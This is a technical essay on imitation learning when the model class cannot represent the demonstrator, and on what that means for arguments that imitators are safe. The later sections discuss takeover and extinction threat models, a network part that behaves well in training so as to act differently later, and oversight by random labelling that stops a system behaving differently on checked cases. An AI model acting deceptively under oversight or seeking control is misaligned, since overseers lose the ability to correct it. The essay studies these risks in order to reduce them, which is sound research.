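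This result does not carry over to robots with continuous controls, such as a steering angle, because no imitator can match a continuous action exactly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that errors in this setting can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this growth.

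When the model class is misspecified, sequence length matters for text too. Suppose documents have 1,000 tokens and the class contains two models. Model 1 predicts 99 percent of documents perfectly but has an excess loss of 1 per token on the rest, which are in a language it cannot represent. Model 2 has an excess loss of 0.009 on every token of every document. Next-token training selects Model 2 because its average excess loss is 0.009 per token, compared with 0.01 for Model 1.

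Over a whole document, however, Model 2's small errors add up to 9, so a typical document is about 8,000 times as probable under the true distribution as under Model 2. Training has picked Model 2 even though its squared distance from the truth is about 1.8, close to the maximum, while Model 1's is at most 0.02.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that ordinary next-token training can produce a squared distance larger than the best achievable by a factor proportional to $H$. The factor can be infinite if a model gives zero probability to a token that occurs, because one such token makes its loss infinite. When the demonstrator is a larger language model whose probabilities are available, the developer can prevent this by mixing a small share of those probabilities into the imitator's predictions when computing the loss.

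### What the barrier means for weights

To remove the factor $H$ by weighting the tokens differently, a developer would have to know which errors to discount. In the example, halving the weight of the foreign-language documents would make training choose Model 1. But Rohatgi and colleagues show that no fixed weighting rule works for every demonstrator.

The proof covers any learner that fits the steps in order, choosing its model of each step from the demonstrator's behaviour up to that step and its earlier choices. Such a learner can have access to the demonstrator's exact probabilities and still do worse than the best model by a factor of order $H$. When each step has its own parameters, the result applies to every loss that is a sum of per-token losses, including losses with weights that depend on a token's position or the preceding text. It also applies to some interactive methods that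 train on situations the imitator itself reaches.

The best model's squared distance in this proof is only $2^{-H}$, so the multiplied error is still negligible, on the order of 0.00002 for 20 tokens. It is an open question whether every per-token method can fail this badly when the misspecification is large enough to matter. For the ordinary logarithmic loss, the factor also appears when the errors are of realistic size.

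A method that judges whole sequences can avoid the factor. The $\rho$-estimator, like disagreement-based regression, compares each candidate $\pi$ with every rival $\pi'$ and chooses

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi'}\, \sum_{i=1}^n \tau\!\left(\frac{\pi(s_i)}{\pi'(s_i)}\right), \qquad \tau(x) = \frac{\sqrt{1/x}-1}{\sqrt{1/x}+1},$$

where $\pi(s_i)$ is the probability of the whole training sequence $s_i$. Because $\tau$ always lies between −1 and 1, no sequence can dominate the sum. In the example, Model 1 gets a score near −1 on most ordinary documents and +1 on the foreign ones, so it easily beats Model 2. With this method, the approximation factor is a constant, independent of $H$.

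The drawback is that the method has to compare all pairs of models, which takes a lot of computation. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant factor, even for simple models that are linear in fixed features. For sequences of zeros and ones, they offer a compromise that splits each sequence into chunks of $K$ tokens and applies a version of the $\rho$-estimator to each chunk. This lowers the factor from $H$ to $H/K$, but the data and computing time needed grow very quickly with $K$.

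### A simple demonstrator outside the class

These results seem at odds with practice. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, point out that next-token training works well even though human writing probably doesn't match any policy in the class. They suggest that the structure of the task may matter more than whether the class contains the demonstrator's policy.

They illustrate the gap with a task that has one situation and five actions, with features −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The demonstrator chooses an action with feature $\varphi$ with probability proportional to $e^{\varphi^2}$, so each of the two extremes gets 47 percent. The imitator's probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta\varphi}$, with one parameter $\theta$. From −2 to 2, these probabilities can only rise, only fall or stay equal, so the imitator cannot favour both extremes. Cloning sets $\theta$ to 0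 and gives every action 20 percent. Weighting the inputs cannot help because the single situation is the only input.

The imitator is a poor copy, since it takes one of the three middle actions 60 percent of the time and the demonstrator only 6 percent. But if the reward is proportional to the feature, as in this example, both earn the same average reward. If the actions were steering angles and a tree stood straight ahead, the imitator would hit it much more often than the demonstrator. Whether an imperfect copy is good enough depends on the reward, which the learner doesn't observe in imitation learning.

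Moulin and colleagues build on this in a method called SPOIL. They assume that the expected future reward of every action, under any policy, is a linear function of known features, rather than assuming that the class contains the demonstrator. Training is a game between two players. The critic chooses the reward estimates under which the recorded actions most outperform the imitator's, and the imitator shifts probability towards actions with higher estimates. With enough recordings, the imitator's reward comes arbitrarily close to the demonstrator's, however complex the demonstrator is. The number of recordings needed depends on the number of features.

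In an artificial task with 500 situations, 1,000 actions and only seven features, SPOIL did well with both a simple demonstrator and one controlled by a neural network. Cloning did much worse with the neural-network demonstrator, even though its policy class contained that demonstrator, because a class that rich needs more data. Moulin and colleagues expect cloning to do better than SPOIL when the task is complex and the demonstrator is simple.

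### Practising where the imitator can go

If an imitator cannot avoid every mistake, practising the task can show which ones hurt its performance most. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this for robots that differ from their demonstrators, for example in their limbs or sensors. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which alternates between finding a reward on which the demonstrator scores higher than the imitator and training the imitator to score higher on that reward.

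Trying every possible sequence of actions would take far too long, so earlier methods started each practice run from a situation in the demonstrator's recordings. This works if the robot can do everything the demonstrator can. But practice doesn't help if it starts from a situation the robot can't reach on its own, such as the middle of a backflip for a robot that can't jump.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore allow other starting points in their algorithm, GUITAR. The best starting points are situations that the robot's best achievable policy would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but data from a less skilled robot with the same body may cover many of these situations. Choosing starting points is much like choosing input weights, because it determines where a limited imitator becomes competent.

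When practice starts from the recordings, misspecification reduces total reward by at most $H\varepsilon_\Pi$ on a task of $H$ steps, where $\varepsilon_\Pi$ measures how far the class can fall short of the best possible improvement to a policy. The researchers emphasise that this bound grows only linearly with $H$ if $\varepsilon_\Pi$ stays constant. But the reward is at most 1 per step, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is below 1. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Without one, finding a good policy for some tasks takes a number of queries proportional to the number of policies in the class, which can be as large as $2^H$, even if the demonstrator will rate any action in any situation.

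In the experiments, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. In one version, a barrier blocked the demonstrator's route, so the robot had to find another. GUITAR was the only practice-based method that solved this version; practice from the demonstrator's situations failed. In a milder version, a time limit kept the robot out of the second half of the maze, and GUITAR learned faster than the alternatives. When the robot's limbs and joints differed from the demonstrator's, GUITAR also learned faster than practice from the normal starting point. Cloning did consistently badly in these tests.

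These experiments gave GUITAR a large advantage, because its starting points came from the best policy the robot could carry out. A developer who already had that policy would not need to train another. The analysis also ignores whether the robot can recover from a mistake.

### Stopping on unfamiliar ground

An imitator can also stop, or hand control back to a person, when its training no longer determines what it should do. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) designed a method for this, SeqRejectron, in *Learning When to Stop*. It uses recordings of the demonstrator's situations and actions in a training environment, and recordings of only the situations in a new environment. For a car, the second kind could be dashcam footage from another city.

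In the simplest version, the developer picks one policy that fits all the training recordings and a few others, called "validators", that fit them equally well. The chosen policy acts until any validator would act differently, then stops, because the disagreement means that the recordings do not determine the correct action. Goel and colleagues prove that a small set of validators is enough, however long the task. At most 20 are needed to keep the share of runs that stop too late at 5 percent on average.

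When the policy class is misspecified, meaning it doesn't contain the demonstrator, the guarantee depends on $\Delta$, the probability that the best policy in the class deviates from the demonstrator at least once in a run. The rate of unnecessary stops in the training environment and the relative loss in the new one are both of order $\sqrt\Delta$, plus terms that shrink with more data. But $\Delta$ can grow quickly with the length of the run. A policy with an independent 0.1 percent chance of error at each step deviates in 63 percent of 1,000-step runs, so the guarantee is of little use for long tasks unless the best policy in the class is extremely close to the demonstrator.

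Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version that trained on 30 recordings and handed control to the demonstrator when it stopped. The table gives the share of the performance gap between the unaided imitator and the demonstrator that it closed, and how often it handed over in the training environment, where it should rarely need to:

| Task | Change in the new environment | Gap closed | Handovers in training environment |
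|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Much of this success came from having several policies to compare, since validators picked at random did about as well as carefully chosen ones on every task except the pendulum. It mattered more that the validators could disagree, because policies with the same weakness can all be confident in the same mistake. On the walker task, simple clones of the imitator closed only 16 percent of the gap. In an easier mode of Freeway, where the demonstrator took the same action in every training situation, the clones never disagreed and the imitator never stopped.

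SeqRejectron also closed none of the gap when the walker was shoved once at the start of a run, because the walker's later situations looked like those in training. The method needs recordings of the demonstrator in the new environment, which may not exist before deployment. It also does not limit how often the imitator stops there, so the imitator could stop in almost every run if the environment changes enough.

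## What limited capacity does to the case for safety through imitation

Stopping protects against an imitator whose training did not settle what to do. Some researchers hope for more than this: that a good enough imitator of people would be safe even when it acts alone. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train the system to do what a person would do in its situation.
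2. Training makes the system do nearly that.
3. A person in that situation would not cause a catastrophe.
4. Therefore the system will not cause one.

The first premise is true of a lot of machine learning. Paul Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, points out that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. The premise is less true of language models that developers train further with reinforcement learning. The third premise requires that the person be chosen with some care.

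The second premise depends on realizability, which means that the model class contains the person's behaviour. If it does, enough data brings the imitator as close to that behaviour as the developer likes in every situation the data cover. If it does not, "nearly" refers only to an average. Suppose one situation in 100,000 is dangerous. An imitator that is wrong in all of these situations and no others has an error rate of 0.001 percent.

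An imitator with a low average loss can also take actions that no person would take. Suppose it matches the person exactly, except that it gives a probability $\delta$ to some action the person never takes. Its excess logarithmic loss is $-\ln(1-\delta)$, which is almost exactly $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. With an excess loss of 0.001 per decision, it could take the action once in 1,000 decisions on average, with a 63 percent chance of taking it at least once in that many decisions. More data would shrink this excess to zero in a realizable problem, but not necessarily in a misspecified one.

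### A robot that can copy only the failures

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a post from Christiano's blog on AI control, considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Such a system is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which rules out most catastrophes in an easily understood way. Christiano finds the idea more sensible than it looks but thinks it has a serious flaw.

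In his example, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95 percent of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5 percent. The robot can stack the blocks only slowly, in 10 seconds, but it can fail just as the person does. The developer would want it to stack slowly. Here is how three policies score on three measures of similarity:

| Robot's policy | Chance that robot and person do the same thing | Divergence from robot to person | Accuracy of the best judge |
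|---|---|---|---|
| Always fail | 5% | 3.0 | 97.5% |
| Fail 5%, stack slowly 95% | 0.25% | infinite | 97.5% |
| Always stack slowly | 0% | infinite | 100% |

The third column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the robot's probability to the person's, averaged over what the robot does. The person never stacks slowly, so the divergence is infinite if the robot has any chance of doing so. If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0, because the person fails 5% of the time.

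Christiano adds that always failing makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the person, but this depends on how the judge is scored. A judge who sees one run, equally likely to be the robot's or the person's, is right 97.5 percent of the time under either of the first two policies. If the judge instead reports probabilities and is scored logarithmically, always failing does make the robot hardest to distinguish.

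Behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss minimises the opposite divergence, from person to robot. Because the robot never stacks quickly, this divergence is infinite for every policy and cannot rank them. To get a ranking, suppose the robot stacks quickly by luck in one trial in 1,000, whatever its policy. Cloning still favours failing, because the robot's average loss is 6.56 if it fails in all other trials, and 6.71 if it fails in 5 percent of trials and stacks slowly in the rest.

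The result changes if the luck depends on trying. Suppose the robot tries to stack in a fraction $q$ of trials and fails on purpose in the others, and one try in 1,000 happens to be quick. The average loss is

$$-0.95\ln(0.001\,q) - 0.05\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.95$. Cloning now produces a robot that nearly always stacks the blocks, almost always slowly. So the objection is strongest when the behaviour the developer wants has nothing in common with the demonstrations.

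In the original example, reweighting the demonstrations can make slow stacking tie with failing as the best imitation but never beat it, because none of the demonstrations contains slow stacking. Any positive weight on the failures, however small, still favours failing. With zero weight on them, only quick successes remain, and every policy matches those equally badly. In the version where luck depends on trying, however, removing the failures makes the robot try every time.

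### Whether capacity is really the problem

Some limits are easy to remove. Christiano suggests that the person operate the AI by remote control, so that the person's outputs have the same format as the AI's. If the AI controls a robot with a slow arm, the person's successes with that arm will be slow too, and the AI can copy them.

One participant in an online discussion of the post made this point and doubted that limited model capacity would be a big issue. Another replied that a robot might fail to learn a policy its body allows for several reasons, including too little capacity, too little data, and training that gets stuck. These correspond to the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors described earlier.

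Christiano explained in the same discussion that the objection was mostly about a different case, in which the system imitates a person aided by AI. In this scheme, a person works with AI assistants, a new model learns to imitate the combination, and copies of that model become the assistants for the next round. The aim is to exceed human ability through imitation alone. One participant quoted this explanation and added that capacity is bound to run out eventually if the rounds continue.

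If the person puts 100 questions to assistants before answering, the next model has to reproduce in one run the result of about 100 model runs. If the person then puts 100 questions to copies of that model, the result draws on about 10,000 of the original runs, and a third round raises this to about a million. Much of this work may be repetitive, and developers can use a larger model in each round, but a demonstrator that improves this quickly will probably exceed what any fixed model class can represent. The method meant to make imitation useful would then cause the second premise to fail.

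### Demonstrators who adapt

The developer can also change the demonstrations. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a three-player game for this. Hugh is a person, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is a second AI system that tries to tell their work apart. Hugh must always complete the task but otherwise tries to look like Arthur. Arthur's training rewards it only for looking like Hugh.

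In the block-stacking example, Eva would soon learn to attribute quick successes to Hugh and collapses to Arthur. Hugh would slow down, and Arthur would learn to stack slowly because a collapse would give it away. The demonstrations would then contain the behaviour the developer wanted. The method changes the demonstrator's behaviour to something the model class already contains, so the class doesn't have to be enlarged.

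The game does not reward Arthur for effects on the outside world. Only Hugh searches for ways to achieve the task, so Christiano considers a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Eva adds some protection, because she could easily tell from a catastrophic action that Arthur had acted.

The drawback is that Arthur can learn only what both players can do without Eva being able to tell them apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, neither can imitate the other, and Arthur doesn't learn to move at all. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur, which requires detailed feedback, a model of Eva's that he can inspect, or explanations of Eva's judgements.

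Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which the person sometimes collects a star and the AI cannot learn to. A classifier may then learn that anyone who collects a star is human. Training the AI to be classified as human could leave it chasing stars and scoring few points, even if it could match the person's score by other means. If the classifier is linear, the person can read the rule from its coefficients, stop collecting stars and have the classifier retrained. Removing such a difference is harder when the two players move through the game in different ways, and the person may need AI help to imitate the AI.

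Christiano suggests that something similar already happens informally, because researchers choose tasks that their systems can do using methods the systems can copy. But if the demonstrator adapts to the system's limits, the third premise has to hold for a person working within those limits, who may be less safe than the same person working normally. For example, a driver who is not allowed to use the mirrors because the system cannot interpret them drives less safely.

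### Other measures of similarity, and rewards

A different measure of similarity could count slow stacking as closer to the person's behavior than failure. One participant in the discussion proposed the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other when the developer sets a cost for each pair of outcomes. Suppose the cost is 1 between a quick and a slow success and 10 between any success and a failure. The distance from the person's behavior is then 9.5 for always failing, 1.45 for always stacking slowly, and 0.95 for stacking slowly 95 percent of the time and failing otherwise. A robot that minimizes this distance therefore stacks slowly most of the time, which is what the developer wants.

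The developer did this by stating that speed matters less than success. If a slow success were ten times as far from a quick success as a failure is, failing would be preferred to succeeding slowly. These judgements are easy to make about blocks, but the participant acknowledged that there may be no great metric for things like written answers to questions.

jessicat (2016), in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, proposes scoring rules that emphasise some aspects of behaviour over others. For a person who writes down numbers, for example, the system could fit a normal distribution and sample from it, which copies the mean and variance but nothing else. A developer can also add a rule of this kind to the usual logarithmic score. The proposal comes with a warning that a system may be acting dangerously wherever it does a task differently from a person. The choice of measure decides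 which differences remain, much as weights on inputs decide where they remain.

The most direct reply is to reward results. Christiano calls maximisation a sensible fallback, whether the developer rewards outcomes or has a person rate how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. The robot would then stack slowly because it can do so and that scores well. But the developer would lose the assurance that made imitation attractive, since a system that searches for high scores may exploit a weakness in the scoring by taking an action no person would take.

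In the online discussion, Christiano mentioned keeping the rewarded policy close to an attempted imitation, though he called such solutions tricky. The block example shows one difficulty. If the policy gets a reward $r$ for a finished stack and a penalty of $\beta$ times its divergence from the imitator, the best policy's probability of stacking is the imitator's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. If the imitator stacks slowly once in 1,000 trials and otherwise fails, $r/\beta$ must exceed 6.9 before stacking becomes more likely than failing. A penalty that weak would also allow large increases in other rare behaviour that scores well.

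### Is a poor imitation dangerous?

A robot that drops blocks is useless but poses little threat. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept extinction. A system that took control and accepted extinction would therefore imitate any human extremely poorly, whereas Cohen and Hutter write that "an advanced imitation learner will likely imitate humans well".

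That last clause is the second premise. Cohen and Hutter then rebut six arguments for the opposite conclusion. In most of them, some part of the imitator takes over its behaviour. None of the six arguments is based on limited capacity, but limited capacity affects at least two of the rebuttals.

The first of these is about David Krueger's argument that "accomplish this goal optimally" is often a simpler rule than "accomplish this goal as a human would". An imitator might learn the simpler rule, and the optimal way to achieve many goals could involve seizing control. Cohen and Hutter reply that people never behave optimally in this sense, so the data count against the rule. If a small change to the model would explain the data better, they expect an advanced algorithm to make that change. This is plausible if the model class contains the better explanation and training can reach it. A model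 without room for all the quirks of human planning has to approximate them, and we can infer little from the average loss about what the approximation does in rare situations.

Limited capacity helps Cohen and Hutter's case in their second rebuttal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how a network might contain a goal-directed part that behaves well during training in order to act differently later. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would add nothing to accuracy during training, because its only useful role would be to approve the output of the part that imitates humans. Training would tend to reuse its parameters to improve predictions. This tendency should be stronger when parameters are scarce. They hedge the argument because it depends on the network's architecture.

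Limited capacity therefore doesn't refute their conclusion. Extinction would take a long series of competent actions, and a model that lacks the capacity to imitate well may also lack the capacity for those. But Christiano argues that a machine can be superhuman in many respects and still unable to match people in others, so an advanced machine may not imitate humans well. The argument also does little to rule out harms far short of extinction, which a moderately poor imitation could cause.

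### Labelling a random sample of decisions

If no model in the class can imitate the person exactly, where the imitation is good depends on the training data. One approach is to make the training data as similar as possible to the cases the system handles in use. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the system runs continuously and a person labels a small random subset of its cases, which become training data. The subset is chosen after the system has decided what to do.

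The order matters because it prevents the system from behaving differently on the cases that a person will check. As long as the system cannot predict which cases those are, the training cases and the others come from the same distribution, so good average behaviour on one set implies good average behaviour on the other. Christiano notes that researchers could make the choice with a cryptographically secure random number generator, but thinks they are unlikely to need one. Unlike a fixed set of recordings, the sample also includes situations that the system's own mistakes create, which are the source of the error growth described in the previous section.

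In the version that accompanies the game with Hugh and Eva, the whole system pauses before acting in the selected cases. Hugh works out his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva then guesses which action is whose. Arthur gains a point if Eva guesses wrong and loses one if she guesses right. In all other cases, Arthur's action goes ahead.

Random labelling gives every case an importance weight of 1, so training minimises the intended average risk. That minimum may still be high, and random labelling is slow to reveal rare failures. If a person labels one decision in 1,000 and a failure occurs once in 10,000 decisions, the training data will contain, on average, one example of it per 10 million decisions.

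The obvious alternative is to give high-stakes cases more weight. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is high-stakes and the class contains only two policies. These are their errors in 100,000 decisions:

| Policy | Routine errors | High-stakes errors |
|---|---|---|
| First | 999 (1%) | 20 (20%) |
| Second | 2,997 (3%) | 2 (2%) |

With equal weights, training picks the first policy. It switches to the second when each high-stakes case counts more than 111 times as much as a routine one. The switch prevents 18 serious errors but adds 1,998 routine ones, which may well be worth it. If the class also contained a policy that always did what the person would do, training would pick that policy under any positive weights, and the extra weight would add no errors once data were plentiful.

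To upweight high-stakes cases, the developer must also be able to recognise them from their inputs. A danger the developer doesn't recognise is weighted as a routine case, so upweighting the known dangers makes the model imitate the person less well on that danger too. The safety argument for a misspecified imitator therefore depends on a list of dangers, although one appeal of imitation was that nobody would have to write one.

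### One label for 100,000 answers

A system could also choose which cases a person labels. Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* poses the open problem of how few labels this would take. Each day the system predicts how a person would answer 100,000 questions, and a person has time to answer only one. The day goes badly if even one prediction is unacceptable.

The problem assumes that some predictor of the person is good enough, though not necessarily perfect, and that any predictor whose expected loss over a day's questions is within 1 bit of that predictor's is also acceptable. A bit is the logarithmic loss from giving the right answer a probability of one half. The system's own predictor is powerful enough that its total loss over any sequence of labelled questions is at most 10 bits more than the good-enough predictor's.

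If the person answers a random question each day, the guarantee is weak. On a bad day, the predictor's total loss over all 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit too high, so the one labelled question may account for only 1/100,000 of a bit on average. The predictor can lose 10 bits in total, which allows 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days, or more than 2,700 years.

Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee needing fewer than about 1,000 labels. In the hard case, there are about $2^{10}$ = 1,024 equally likely models, each of which makes one prediction that the others do not share. A label on the question where one model differs from the rest can test only that model, so the learner may have to test nearly all of them.

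If the predictor had an explicit list of hypotheses, with at least a thousandth of its probability on good ones, standard methods would limit the number of bad days to about 1,000. Each day, the person would answer the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. But a neural network has no such list. The learner could look for questions that the network will answer badly, but a high loss does not show that a better answer was possible. If a person would answer a question by tossing a coin, even a perfect predictor has a loss of 1 bit on it. The useful quantity is the gap between the network's loss and the good-enough predictor's, and Christiano knows of no clear way to estimate it.

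The problem is harder when people have AI assistance. To count the prime numbers of 100 binary digits, a person might ask assistants how many begin with 10 and how many with 11. The assistants split their questions in the same way, so the number of possible questions is astronomical, and one absurd count far down this tree of questions can spoil the final answer. A guarantee that weakens as the number of questions grows is therefore useless, so Christiano wants one that depends only on the 10 bits.

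Existing theory doesn't cover this. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) observe that active learning research usually assumes either a very simple model class or test cases drawn independently from a distribution the learner can access during training. They call both assumptions far too strong for the general case, especially when the system's behaviour affects the data it meets. They also want a guarantee that the system will make no significant mistakes after some period, so methods that are right 95 percent of the time would not be enough.

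### Asking when the models disagree

The most general guarantee for an imitator that asks for help comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator acts in a world that never restarts, so it cannot crash a car and begin again with a new one. It starts with a list of possible demonstrator policies, which may be infinite, and a prior weight for each. At every step it does the following:

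1. It updates the weights using the actions that the demonstrator has chosen so far.
2. It ranks the policies by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept policies assigns to it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it lets the demonstrator choose the action.

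Suppose the imitator has kept two policies. One gives an action probability 0.7 and its only alternative 0.3, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.6 for the first and 0.3 for the second, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.1. If the true policy is among those kept, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. This addresses the earlier worry that an imitator might give a small probability to actions that no person takes.

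If $w$ is the prior weight of the true policy, Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy always stays among those kept with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. They also limit the probability $\theta_t$ of asking at step $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \;\le\; |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop entirely. A further theorem shows that if an event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in control, it stays unlikely with the imitator in control. This theorem requires that the world and the demonstrator react in the same way to an action whoever chose it.

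These guarantees are numerically very weak. Suppose there are two actions, $w$ = 1/1,000 and $\alpha$ = 1/100,000, so that the true policy stays on the list with probability at least 99 percent. The right-hand side is then about $5\times10^{19}$, which would allow the imitator to ask in a tenth of all steps for longer than any system will run. For an event in the first step, the last theorem gives a probability below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability is under roughly $10^{-1,600,000}$, so in effect it protects only against things the demonstrator would never do. Showing the imitator many demonstrations at the start could raise the weight of the true policy and greatly improve the bounds, since they depend on roughly the fourth power of $1/w$.

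In a small simulation, the method did much better than the bounds. An imitator with about half a million candidate policies learned to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or roughly 4 percent of the times a client needed a recommendation.

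All these results assume that the demonstrator's policy is on the list. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption a main weakness and say it is infeasible in many contexts. They think it plausible that a list containing a good approximation of the policy would also keep bad events unlikely, but they leave the proof to future work.

An imitator with limited capacity can become confident in a policy that doesn't match the demonstrator. In the two-question survey, suppose the demonstrator says yes with probability 0.9 to A and 0.2 to B, but every policy on the imitator's list uses one probability for both. If the imitator requests help equally often on the two questions, the weights concentrate on policies close to 0.55. Because these policies use nearly the same probability, the imitator almost stops asking for help, and it says yes to B more than half the time. If nine in ten of its requests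 had concerned A, it would have said yes to both questions with probability near 0.83 and been just as confident.
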